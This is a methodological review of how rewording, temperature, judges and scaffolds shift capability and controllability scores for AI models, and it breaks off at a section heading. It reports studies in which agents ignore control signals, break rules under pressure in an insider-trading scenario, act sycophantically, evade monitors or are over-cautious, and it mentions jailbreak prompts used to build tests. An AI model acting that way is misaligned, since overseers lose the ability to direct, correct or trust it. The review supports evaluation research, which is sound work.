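# How prompts and elicitation effort distort measurements of AI controllability

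## What is a controllability score, and what counts as error in it?

Large language models are programs that learn from text to produce text. Companies now build them into systems that write software, search for information, send messages and operate other programs. Some of these systems handle many kinds of work and others only a few. AI safety researchers want to know whether the more general systems are harder to control, meaning that they follow human direction less reliably.

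An agent with almost any goal does better with more resources and less interference, so a more capable agent might have more ways to resist correction. But it might also be easier to control, because it understands its instructions better. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 experimental studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They didn't rate it higher mainly because of the quality of the measurements; few of the studies had negative results.

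To test the question directly, a researcher needs two scores for each system. A capability score measures what the system can do on a test or set of tests, and it serves as a measure of generality if the tests cover many kinds of task. A controllability score measures how reliably the system follows direction, correction and limits from the people responsible for it. The researcher then checks whether one score falls as the other rises. However, both scores for the same system change with the wording, tools and settings chosen for each test.

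### Two numbers for each system

Evaluators usually calculate a capability score by averaging test results. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) adopts and extends, gives equal weight to its component tests, which cover reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following, work with long documents and multi-step tasks with tools. A single average can summarize these varied abilities because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found that a single common factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead proposes scoring breadth directly, by giving a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five task domains and combining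 the marks into a generality score between 0 and 1.

The other axis is less settled. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, call a system controllable if it stays "reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable" by explicit signals while it runs, and remains useful when nobody sends such a signal. Their benchmark has 900 tasks, each with an objective, a control condition, a behaviour that the condition forbids and a criterion for failure. They count how often the agent shows the forbidden behaviour. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without extra safeguards did so in 63% of tasks, so its compliance rate (the share of test cases in which a system does what the authorised instruction or rule requires) was 37%. Other tests count how often a model refuses forbidden requests, answers honestly, or lies or commits sabotage when a scenario gives it the chance.

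Evaluators have to choose what counts as following an instruction. Uuk and colleagues adopt four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, the system follows the literal order, and under implicit control, it applies common sense to the order. Under intention-based control, it infers what the person probably wants, and under delegated control, it acts on its own estimate of what people would approve of, without waiting for an order. If a user tells an assistant to "clear the folder" and the folder holds the only copy of a contract, deleting everything passes under explicit control but may well fail under intention-based control.

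Some controllability scores also measure capability. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates 13 models on 29 tasks, groups the results into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, and multiplies the three. This makes sense for estimating danger, since a model that can't do harm is not much of a threat. But the score is poorly suited to testing whether capability and control are related, because a model that gains only in capability automatically gets a worse score. Conversely, the Intelligence Index is a capability score that includes instruction following, so a more compliant model looks more capable.

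Some papers, including OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, use "controllability" in a different sense, to mean a model's control over its own written reasoning.

### What goes into a test

Suppose a company gives its email assistant one rule, which is to send nothing to an outside address without a manager's approval. The company writes 20 test cases to see how well the assistant follows the rule.

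The *model* is the trained network that takes in text and returns text. The *prompt* is the text it receives in each case, such as a salesperson's request to get the price list to a supplier by noon. The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that the operator puts before the conversation, and it contains the approval rule. The model cannot send anything on its own, so it needs a *scaffold*, a program that gives it the mailbox and the address book, splits up the work and feeds the results back. *Temperature* is a sampling setting that controls how much the output varies when the same prompt is repeated.

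A *judge*, either a person or a second model, then reads what happened and scores it. The judge's instructions determine whether, for example, an assistant that writes the email but leaves it in the drafts folder has complied. These instructions can set odd criteria. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), one prompt for judging instruction following has the judge rate from 0 to 4 how closely a fragment of text relates to the topic of the instruction, and ignore everything else. Text can therefore score a 4 by being on topic, without following the instruction.

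*Elicitation* is the work of getting a system to show what it can or will do, through better prompts, tools, scaffolds, more computing power or further training. Elicitation effort is how much of this work a system received, measured in staff time, attempts or compute. For capability tests, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to badly misjudge what a model can do. The usual risk is a score that is too low, because the model has abilities it does not display under default settings. But an evaluator can also make the score too high by tuning the prompts too closely to the test.

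Suppose the assistant follows the rule in 18 of the 20 cases, a compliance rate of 90%. The company then rewrites the rule from "Do not send external mail without approval" to "External mail requires approval", and the assistant follows it in only 15 cases, or 75%. The two versions are *equivalent prompts*, meaning that they ask for the same thing in different words. The assistant's score could therefore be reported as 90% or 75%, depending on which wording the company uses.

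### The true score and its errors

Psychologists and examiners have dealt with this sort of trouble for about a century, and their oldest tool is a single line:

observed score = true score + error

Classical test theory assumes that error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. According to Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, most AI evaluations rely on this theory without mentioning it, because a plain average over test questions measures ability only if the errors cancel.

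Nobody ever observes the true score. *Item Response Theory* (2021) gives the standard definition, which is the average score a person would get over an infinite number of independent sittings of the same test if they forgot the questions each time. Nobody can test a person this way, but an evaluator can come close with a language model, because a model without stored memory starts every conversation afresh and the test can be run as often as the budget allows. Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment, so repeat runs agree almost perfectly. By the standard definition, the email test then has hardly any error, even though a harmless change of wording lowered the score by 15 points.

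So repeating the same test covers too narrow a set of conditions for this purpose, and other writers average over something else. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) treats an essay's true score as the average over a population of raters. Jo and Wilson average over the natural ways of phrasing a question. The same system can have a different value on each of these averages, so a true score exists only relative to a stated set of acceptable test conditions.

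In the email example, the company might list ten wordings of the rule that it considers equivalent and find an average compliance rate of 80% across them. The true score relative to that list, with everything else fixed, is 80%, so the 90% from the first wording contains an error of 10 points. But if the company will only ever use the first wording, 90% is the true score and the 10-point difference is not an error.

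Errors also differ in whether repetition reduces them. Suppose the company raises the temperature, runs the first wording three more times and gets 17, 19 and 18 cases out of 20. That scatter is *random error*, and it averages out. But the average settles near 90%, and a hundred more runs would not bring it down to 80%. The remaining 10 points are *systematic error*, which pushes scores in one direction and does not average out. If the company cares about every request its staff might make, the choice of cases also adds error. With a true rate of 80%, the score on a random draw of 20 cases has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 points.

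Jo and Wilson write the systematic parts into the equation. In a slightly shortened form it is

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

where φ is the observed score on a question and θ the true one. The term s(x) is the shift that comes from phrasing, r(h) the shift from settings such as temperature, g(c) the shift from context such as the system prompt, and ε the random remainder. An evaluator can recover θ only if the phrasing shifts average zero over the range of natural phrasings, and only by sampling that range. Most benchmarks have one phrasing per question, often from the same few writers, so the shifts may well lean the same way. Drawing a fresh wording for every repetition would turn much of this systematic error into random error, which more testing can then shrink.

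For comparing models, a shift that hits all of them equally does no harm. If the first wording adds 10 points to every assistant on the market, their order stays as it was. The harm comes from a *model-by-condition interaction*, where a change of prompt, scaffold or judge affects some models more than others, or in opposite directions. (An instruction that changes behaviour because the system is obeying it is another matter, since that may be the very control the test is meant to detect.)

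Two more terms describe the quality of the whole test. *Reliability* is the share of the differences between measured scores that reflects real differences between the systems, from 0 to 1. It depends on the entire set-up, including the test material. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which a coefficient of 0.52 seemed to reflect the quality of the judge, but a judge that made no errors would have produced the same figure. *Validity* is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Lin illustrates both with thermometers. A thermometer whose readings swing by eight degrees Fahrenheit while the patient stays well is unreliable. A clinical thermometer in boiling water steadily shows the top of its scale, so its readings are consistent but not a valid measure of the water's temperature.

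An AI system can score well on a controllability test because it lacks the ability to misbehave. An assistant that can't work the mail program never sends an unauthorised email, so it scores 100% on the company's test. The simulations of Huang and colleagues have the same problem. They count a failure only when the agent both completes the risky objective and gets past the monitor, which a weak agent may be unable to do however badly disposed it is. Another possible source of error is that behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues rated their 19 studies on this too and gave none a high mark.

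### Best, typical and worst behaviour

Suppose the assistant complies 95% of the time with the most favourable of the ten wordings, 80% with a typical one and 55% with the least favourable. These are its best-case, typical and worst-case scores. All three are correct, but they measure different things, and the relevant one tends to differ between the two axes.

A capability score is usually meant to measure the best a system can do. If a model solves a problem with one sensible prompt and fails with another, most evaluators would say that it can solve the problem. A compliance score should instead measure typical behaviour in ordinary use, or the worst behaviour that an unlucky or hostile prompt can bring out, since keeping a rule under one particular phrasing does not make an assistant controllable. Li and colleagues lean towards the worst case, and drafted their candidate tasks with jailbreak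 and other adversarial prompting strategies. Even so, a test on a fixed set of prompts only samples the bad cases. *Controllable AI* (2026) contrasts benchmark scores with mathematical certificates, which hold for any distribution of prompts but so far cover only single features or layers of a model.

Elicitation effort therefore affects capability and controllability scores differently, so spending the same number of hours on both tests does not make them comparable. Trying more prompts on a capability test and keeping the best result can only raise the score, while searching for a prompt that breaks the rule can only lower a worst-case compliance score. For a typical compliance score, extra runs under realistic conditions make the estimate more precise and should not change it on average.

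The same adjustment can make a capability test more accurate and a compliance test less accurate. NAAIMES mentions that an evaluator who wants the upper bound of a model's capability may need to rework prompts to reduce refusals. Refusals hide what the model can do, but on a compliance test a refusal may be the correct answer. NAAIMES wrote its elicitation advice for capability tests and excludes tests of how a model tends to behave.

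*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capabilities and tendencies, which it calls propensities, with different formulas. For a capability, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. More ability always raises this probability. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain band. For example, an email assistant with too little caution mails the price list to a stranger, while one with too much asks for a manager's approval before inviting a colleague to lunch. A test made up only of forbidden emails would give the over-cautious assistant full marks.

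They also object to measuring tendencies with simple rates, because a rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, for example, the GPT-5.2 agent failed to yield in 63% of all tasks but in 93% of those about gathering information on internal systems. With a larger share of those tasks, the same agent would have scored as less controllable.

### Scales without natural units

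Neither axis has a fixed unit like a degree or a metre. Compliance rises by five points whether it goes from 50% to 55% or from 90% to 95%, but the first rise removes a tenth of the failures and the second removes half. The meaning of five points on a capability index depends on which tests it includes and how it weights them. One could stretch either scale in some places and compress it in others, and as long as the order of the systems stayed the same, there would be little reason to call the new scale worse than the old one.

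This favours comparing ranks. A rank correlation such as Spearman's ranks the systems on each axis and measures how far the two orders agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for exactly the reverse. Stretching either scale doesn't change it, but it ignores the size of the gaps. Two assistants at 80% and 85% on a 20-case test differ by a single email, yet a rank correlation counts that the same as a much larger gap between neighbours. Ranks also don't help when the test conditions suit one model better than another, because an uneven shift of a few points can make two neighbours swap places.

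## How far do rewording and repeated sampling move the scores?

Most of the evidence on rewording comes from capability tests. These usually have an answer key, so researchers can rerun them under hundreds of wordings and score the results easily. There is much less evidence from compliance tests, and it is newer.

### Early reports of very large effects

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the layout of prompts but not their wording, changing details such as the punctuation after "Answer", capitalization and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, but for one model, LLaMA-2-13B, it reached 76 points on one task.

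Layout also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the losing model would win by at least two points under a different layout.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, similarly varied the wording of instructions, using 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. In one case, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. This is a model-by-condition interaction, since the same edit had opposite effects on two sizes of one model.

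On 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of valid wordings also put the models in mostly opposite orders. But each task had about 175 to 240 wordings, or more than 15,000 pairs per task, so this result describes the worst pair, not a typical one.

Both groups scored answers mechanically. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which permitted answer the model rated most probable, and the gaps were even larger when they instead compared the start of the model's text with the expected answer. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the expected text on their BIG-bench tasks.

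### How a scoring rule can make a stable model look unstable

Suppose a model can correctly answer 90 of 100 multiple-choice questions. With one prompt, it replies with just a letter, and a scoring program that looks for a letter at the start of the reply gives it 90%. With another prompt, it gives the same answers but begins 40% of its replies with wording like "The correct option is B". The program marks those replies wrong, and the score falls to 54%.

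Scoring by probability can fail in a similar way. The program compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next word and takes the highest as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. If the prompt makes the model likely to start with "The", all four letters get tiny probabilities, and which letter ranks highest may have little to do with the answer the model would have written.

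In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring method. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared mechanical scoring with a language model acting as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with about half a point under the judge.

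The ranking of models also became steadier. Among the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50 for the same models. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the rule-based scorer could already recognise equivalent expressions, and its correlation was 0.96, the same as the judge's. So a rule-based scorer can work well if it accepts every correct way of writing the answer.

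Average scores can stay steady while many individual answers change. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, but these changes largely cancelled out in the average. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several earlier papers with the same pattern, in which paraphrases change individual answers while overall accuracy and rough rankings hold. These changes hardly matter when measuring average capability, but they do matter when testing a rule that must never be broken, because each individual case counts.

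The wording of a judge's prompt can also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models using five paraphrases of the judge's instructions. On one task, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and a Qwen model from first to fourth, depending on the paraphrase. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, the order never changed. Using a judge therefore removes one source of error but may add another, depending on the task.

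### Rewording with newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on two commercial models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and on six open models. They changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the correct answer. For each kind of change, they measured how far accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst version, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

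| Model | Paraphrase | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra symbols or blank lines around the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 points | 6.5 points | 1.9 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 points | 9.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 points | 7.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 points | 9.4 points | 21.6 points |

Paraphrasing lowered most of these models' scores by less than a point, which fits the findings of Hua and colleagues. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a language model may tidy up a question in ways that make it easier for other language models. Typos and odd spacing lowered every model's score by several points. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing before answering reduced its average loss from word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

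In comparisons between models, how unevenly prompt changes affect the scores matters more than how large the effects are. Extra symbols around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 20 points more than Claude Opus 4.5's, and paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's by five points more. A single prompt change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these ranking changes may be due to chance, since Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. They treat the observed variation as an upper limit on what the prompts caused.

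Tests of agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, show the same unevenness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that models differed substantially in how much a superficial paraphrase of the instructions affected them, and that reliability did not rise uniformly with capability.

### Rewording tests of compliance

In July 2026, a small team spent five days checking whether rewording also changes the results of alignment tests, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. The three tests covered honesty, attempts to persuade people, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model wrote 26 variations of each starting prompt, including some with typos or a different tone or framing. The team ran all the prompts on 14 models of widely varying capability.

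Most prompt variations raised misalignment scores in some models and tests and lowered them in others. More capable models were not consistently more or less sensitive to wording, and deeper changes, such as a shift in sentiment, did not reliably have larger effects than typos. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt moved almost every model's scores more than repeating it unchanged did. This was less clear in the other two tests.

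Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently made models more sycophantic. More capable models shifted less, though much of that trend came from a few weak Llama models. It is also doubtful whether a hypothetical version of a prompt counts as equivalent, because a person might reasonably answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one.

The honesty and persuasion tests each had only two starting prompts, and the sycophancy test had three. The team ran each starting prompt 20 times and each variation four times. With two starting prompts, a yes-or-no score for one model under one variation is based on eight runs, so its standard error can be as high as 18 points. A real 20-point shift in one model's score would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

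Averaging over 14 models reduces that error to around five points. But all 14 models faced the same two situations, so adding models doesn't help predict the results in a third. The test can show that wording sometimes changes behaviour in these two situations, but not how large the effect typically is. Its failure to find a link with capability is only weak evidence that no link exists. The result for hypothetical framing also needs some caution, because 26 variations and three tests make 78 comparisons, and about four of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

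A separate experiment examined a single scenario in more depth. In this scenario, published in 2024, a model working as a share trader comes under pressure and can trade on inside information. The experimenters wrote 200 versions of the prompt, some much shorter than the original, some much longer and some about the same length, and ran each one 100 times per model. With 100 runs, the standard error for one version is at most five percentage points.

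Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the rule under any version of the prompt. Meta's Llama 3 broke it in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, but in only about 1% with much shorter versions. Alibaba's Qwen 3 broke it in 0% of runs with much shorter versions and about 30% with slightly shorter ones. Llama 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were therefore more than 85 points apart with the published prompt, but almost equally compliant with the much shorter versions.

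The experimenters suspect that the published prompt had entered the newer models' training data and created a blind spot. They didn't test this directly, and new versions of about the same length also produced more violations. A simpler explanation is that much shorter versions leave out some of the pressure that tempts the model. In that case the versions are not equivalent, and part of the difference is a real response to the situation.

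Rewording the rule itself can also matter. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models as content moderators that flag messages breaking a written policy. The benchmark XSTest includes harmless requests that look dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of these under the original policy text, but 49% under a paraphrase. The same paraphrase moved the false-alarm rate of Qwen2.5-7B by only three points and that of Gemma-2-9B by one. The effect was small for most models, but a comparison that includes Llama 3.1 8B could change greatly with the wording.

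### What temperature does

Even with fixed wording, a model can respond differently each time. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token it could write next. The software divides each score by the temperature, converts the results into probabilities that add up to one, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and the model calculates new scores for the next step. In symbols, the probability of token i is

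pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's score, T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens.

Suppose a user asks a model for something forbidden, and the reply can start with either "Sorry", which has a score of 2, or "Sure", which has a score of 0. At temperature 1, the chance of "Sure" is about 12%. At temperature 0.5 it falls to about 2%, and at temperature 2 it rises to about 27%. The first word often determines the rest of the reply, so one random draw can decide whether the model refuses.

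Dividing by a temperature of 0 is impossible, so at that setting the software takes the highest-scoring token. Many evaluators choose this setting to make runs repeatable, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

One problem is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A server that processes requests in batches may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. The differences are normally tiny, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one scores highest, and two replies to the same prompt may then diverge.

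Temperature 0 can also hide how close a decision was. If "Sorry" scores 2.0 and "Sure" scores 1.9, the model refuses every time at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it would output "Sure" in about 48% of runs. A compliance score measured at temperature 0 therefore doesn't describe the behavior of a model that a company runs at temperature 1.

### Repeating the same prompt

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals change from run to run. He ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts.

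Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's runs that received its most common label. It averaged 0.977 at temperature 0 and 0.942 at temperature 1. Most prompts were therefore very stable, and a minority accounted for most of the label changes. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, perhaps because it is less obvious that the model should refuse them.

Even at temperature 0, between 5 and 12% of prompts received more than one label. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical replies across seeds for 73% of prompts at this setting, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%.

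A single run gave the same label as the majority of all 20 runs, which used a mix of temperatures, for 92.4% of prompts. With the temperature fixed, agreement with the majority of five runs was between 94.2 and 97.7%. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model refuses a particular request would therefore benefit from running it several times.

The average over a long test is much more reliable. Suppose the model's response to 10% of the 876 prompts is a coin toss and its response to the rest never changes. A single run of the test then has a standard error from sampling of only about half a point. With 20 prompts, two of them coin tosses, it would be about 3.5 points.

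Some of the changes in label come from the judge. When Larsen kept only the replies on which two judges agreed, the share of prompts with a changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The share also depends on how partial help is scored. Counting it as refusal reduced the share from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as full help reduced it to 17.8%. Considerable instability remains under every rule.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) shows how far such an estimate can fall after a careful check. Kadadekar sent the same prompts to three small models at temperature 0, alone and in batches of different sizes, and looked for changes in the labels. Automatic scoring found changes in 0.51% of the safety cases and 0.14% of the capability cases, which seemed to show that batching mainly affects safety.

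He then read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words, and the scoring program had marked only one response as a refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. It rests on one person's reading, but Hua and colleagues found the same error in capability tests. In a larger run with 15 models, safety and capability labels changed about equally often, so the apparent contrast between them disappeared.

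The real changes seemed to come from the arithmetic. Kadadekar reran 55 cases where the label had changed before. With standard software, 22 changed again. With software that gives the same result whatever the batch size, none did, and every reply was word-for-word the same.

Kadadekar's rate is far below Larsen's 5 to 12% at temperature 0. The two aren't directly comparable, because Larsen used only harmful prompts, three labels and five runs per prompt. Larsen checked his judge on identical replies, and its label changed in only 0.2% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B. But identical replies are easier to label consistently than refusals with the same meaning in different words, which caused Kadadekar's false changes. Larsen's figure may therefore still contain some errors of that sort.

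Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran each of 90 safety prompts on four models, 100 times at temperature 0 and fewer times at higher temperatures. On a short test with three runs per prompt, Google's Gemma 3N E4B had scored 0.978 out of 1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had scored 0.989. In the longer test, Gemma failed in 19.5% of runs and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that short tests hide differences in reliability.

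Repetition alone can't explain so large a gap. The average of three runs estimates the same quantity as the average of 100 runs, only less precisely. Three runs of 90 prompts produce 270 replies, and the chance error in their average is at most about three points. Even if every failing reply received half marks, a score of 0.978 would mean that only 4.4% of replies failed. The two tests probably differed in how they scored replies, not just in how often they ran the prompts.

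The definition of failure also changes the comparison. If only harmful replies count, Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS. Also counting evasive replies without an explicit refusal raises the ratio to about 11, and adding incoherent replies lowers it to 2.5.

Temperature had little effect on three of the four models. The fourth, GPT-OSS, failed in about 3% of runs at temperature 0.8, compared with 8% at 0. Higher temperature makes replies more variable, but it doesn't always make a model less compliant on average.

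### Why repetition affects averages and worst cases differently

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that it follows the rule in 100 straight runs is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

| Number of runs | Expected failure rate | Standard error of that rate | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
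| 1 | 1% | 9.9 points | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 3.1 points | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 point | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.3 points | more than 99.9% |

With repeated sampling, the average failure rate stays at 1%, but a worst-case score that counts a single failure gets steadily worse. Best-case capability scores rise in the same way. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

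This makes it unfair to compare worst-case scores from different numbers of runs. An evaluator who runs the model with the 1% failure rate 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing a failure, while one who runs a model with a 2% failure rate only ten times has an 18% chance. The model that breaks the rule twice as often will usually look better. Similarly, Larsen's count of prompts with a changed label would have been higher with 40 runs instead of 20.

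The calculation also holds only if the runs are independent and equally likely to fail. A failure rate of 1% might instead mean that the model always fails on one prompt in 100 and never on the other 99. In that case, repeating one of the 99 safe prompts will never reveal a failure, and the evaluator would have to try more prompts or more wordings to find one.

New wordings also act like extra attempts. In *The Wording Effect*, IBM researchers Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) rewrote 500 problems from each of three capability benchmarks, with about 20 valid versions per problem, and tested eight open models on them. On average, the share of problems a model solved under at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved under every wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in their original form, 99.2% under at least one wording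 and 38.2% under all of them.

Variation between runs could account for some of the extreme sensitivity to wording that those figures suggest. A model with a 95% chance of solving each version of a problem, whatever the wording, would solve all 20 versions only 36% of the time, which is close to Phi-4's result. Thakur and colleagues ran each version only once, at temperature 0, so they can't separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. Wording surely played a part, because the models largely agreed on which kinds of change did the most damage. Breaking a problem into a string of smaller questions made 49% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 12% for adding blank space.

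They also found that stronger models lost more correct answers than they gained, while some weaker models gained more than they lost. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, net loss correlated with the original score at 0.98. Much of this is arithmetic, because a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points and lose up to 95, while one that starts at 10% can gain up to 90 and lose at most ten. A researcher who used net loss to measure unreliability would conclude that more capable models are less reliable, even if every model were equally likely to change its answer.

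## How far do scaffolds, answer formats and compute limits move the scores?

Rewording changes one text that a model reads, while a scaffold can change all of them, along with the model's tools and its chances to correct a mistake. The answer format affects what counts as a success, and the compute limit affects how long the model can work towards one.

### What each scaffold passes to the model

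Suppose a user lists four towns and asks which had the most residents in 1990. Without a scaffold, the model receives the question once and answers from memory.

The simplest scaffold is a single loop of reasoning and acting, called ReAct. The model reads the question, writes a thought and calls a tool such as a web search. The scaffold then calls the model again with everything so far, including the tool's result, and repeats this until the model answers.

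In a planner-executor scaffold, the planner reads the question and writes a plan, but has no tools. The executor starts from a fresh prompt containing the plan and carries it out with tools. If the plan leaves out the year the question asks about, the executor may look up the wrong figures.

Some scaffolds have several roles, and the same model usually plays all of them under different instructions. For example, a planner, an actor and a rater can share one record of the work, and the rater sends the work back until the answer looks right. In a simpler version, a critic reads the first answer and the model may then revise it.

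In map-reduce, one call breaks the question into sub-questions, and separate calls, known as workers, each answer one without seeing the rest. A last call, which also receives the original question, combines the workers' answers. In the example, a worker might receive only "Which town had the most residents in 1990?" and name a town that isn't on the user's list.

Every scaffold also brings its own prompts and often its own tools. When a score changes with the scaffold, any of these could be the reason.

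### Scaffolds and capability

GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 of these questions under three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. Starace preregistered the design and predictions. The scores on the 86 harder questions were as follows.

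| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner with executor | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% (70%) | 82% (66%) | 28 points (14) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% (62%) | 71% (60%) | 22 points (10) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% (43%) | 24% (22%) | 26 points (20) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points |

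The main figures leave out 314 runs that crashed because of a software defect, and the figures in brackets count those runs as wrong answers. The crashes happened when Anthropic's service returned an error code that its published software could not read. All 314 were Claude runs with one of the two planning scaffolds, so counting them as failures makes those scaffolds look worse than they were.

Leaving out the crashed runs could also skew the comparison, since they may have involved harder questions than the rest. Under the scaffold with a rater, 43 of Opus's 258 runs crashed this way. That scaffold's lead over ReAct would be 14 points if Opus would have failed all 43, and 31 points if it would have solved them all. On the 53 easier questions, where ReAct had seemed to be Opus's best scaffold, leaving out the crashed runs reduced ReAct's lead from 13 points to 3.

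Starace predicted that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold. Without the crashed runs, the Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of all. A statistical test confirmed that scaffolds affected the models differently, but not in the predicted direction, and he rejected the prediction.

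That doesn't mean sensitivity grows with capability. The 95% interval for Opus's gap on the harder questions runs from 21 to 36 points and Haiku's from 17 to 36, so the two gaps are indistinguishable. GPT-5.5, another flagship model, had the smallest gap. Opus also scored over 80% on the easier questions with every scaffold, which may have left little room for its scores to vary. Because the gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, chance alone makes it positive. For GPT-5.5, no two scaffolds differed by more than chance could explain.

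The scaffolds' unequal tools are a bigger problem. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Opus's 28-point gap is between ReAct and a planning scaffold, so it might come largely from the search tool.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so tools can't explain the differences between their scores. The effect of switching scaffolds clearly depended on the model. Moving from the scaffold with a rater to the one with an executor lowered Haiku's score by 26 points (20 if crashed runs count as wrong), raised Gemini's by 11 and changed Opus's by one.

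To control costs, Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it acts. A model that already plans this way might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the gaps could differ in ordinary use.

### Does the order of the models change?

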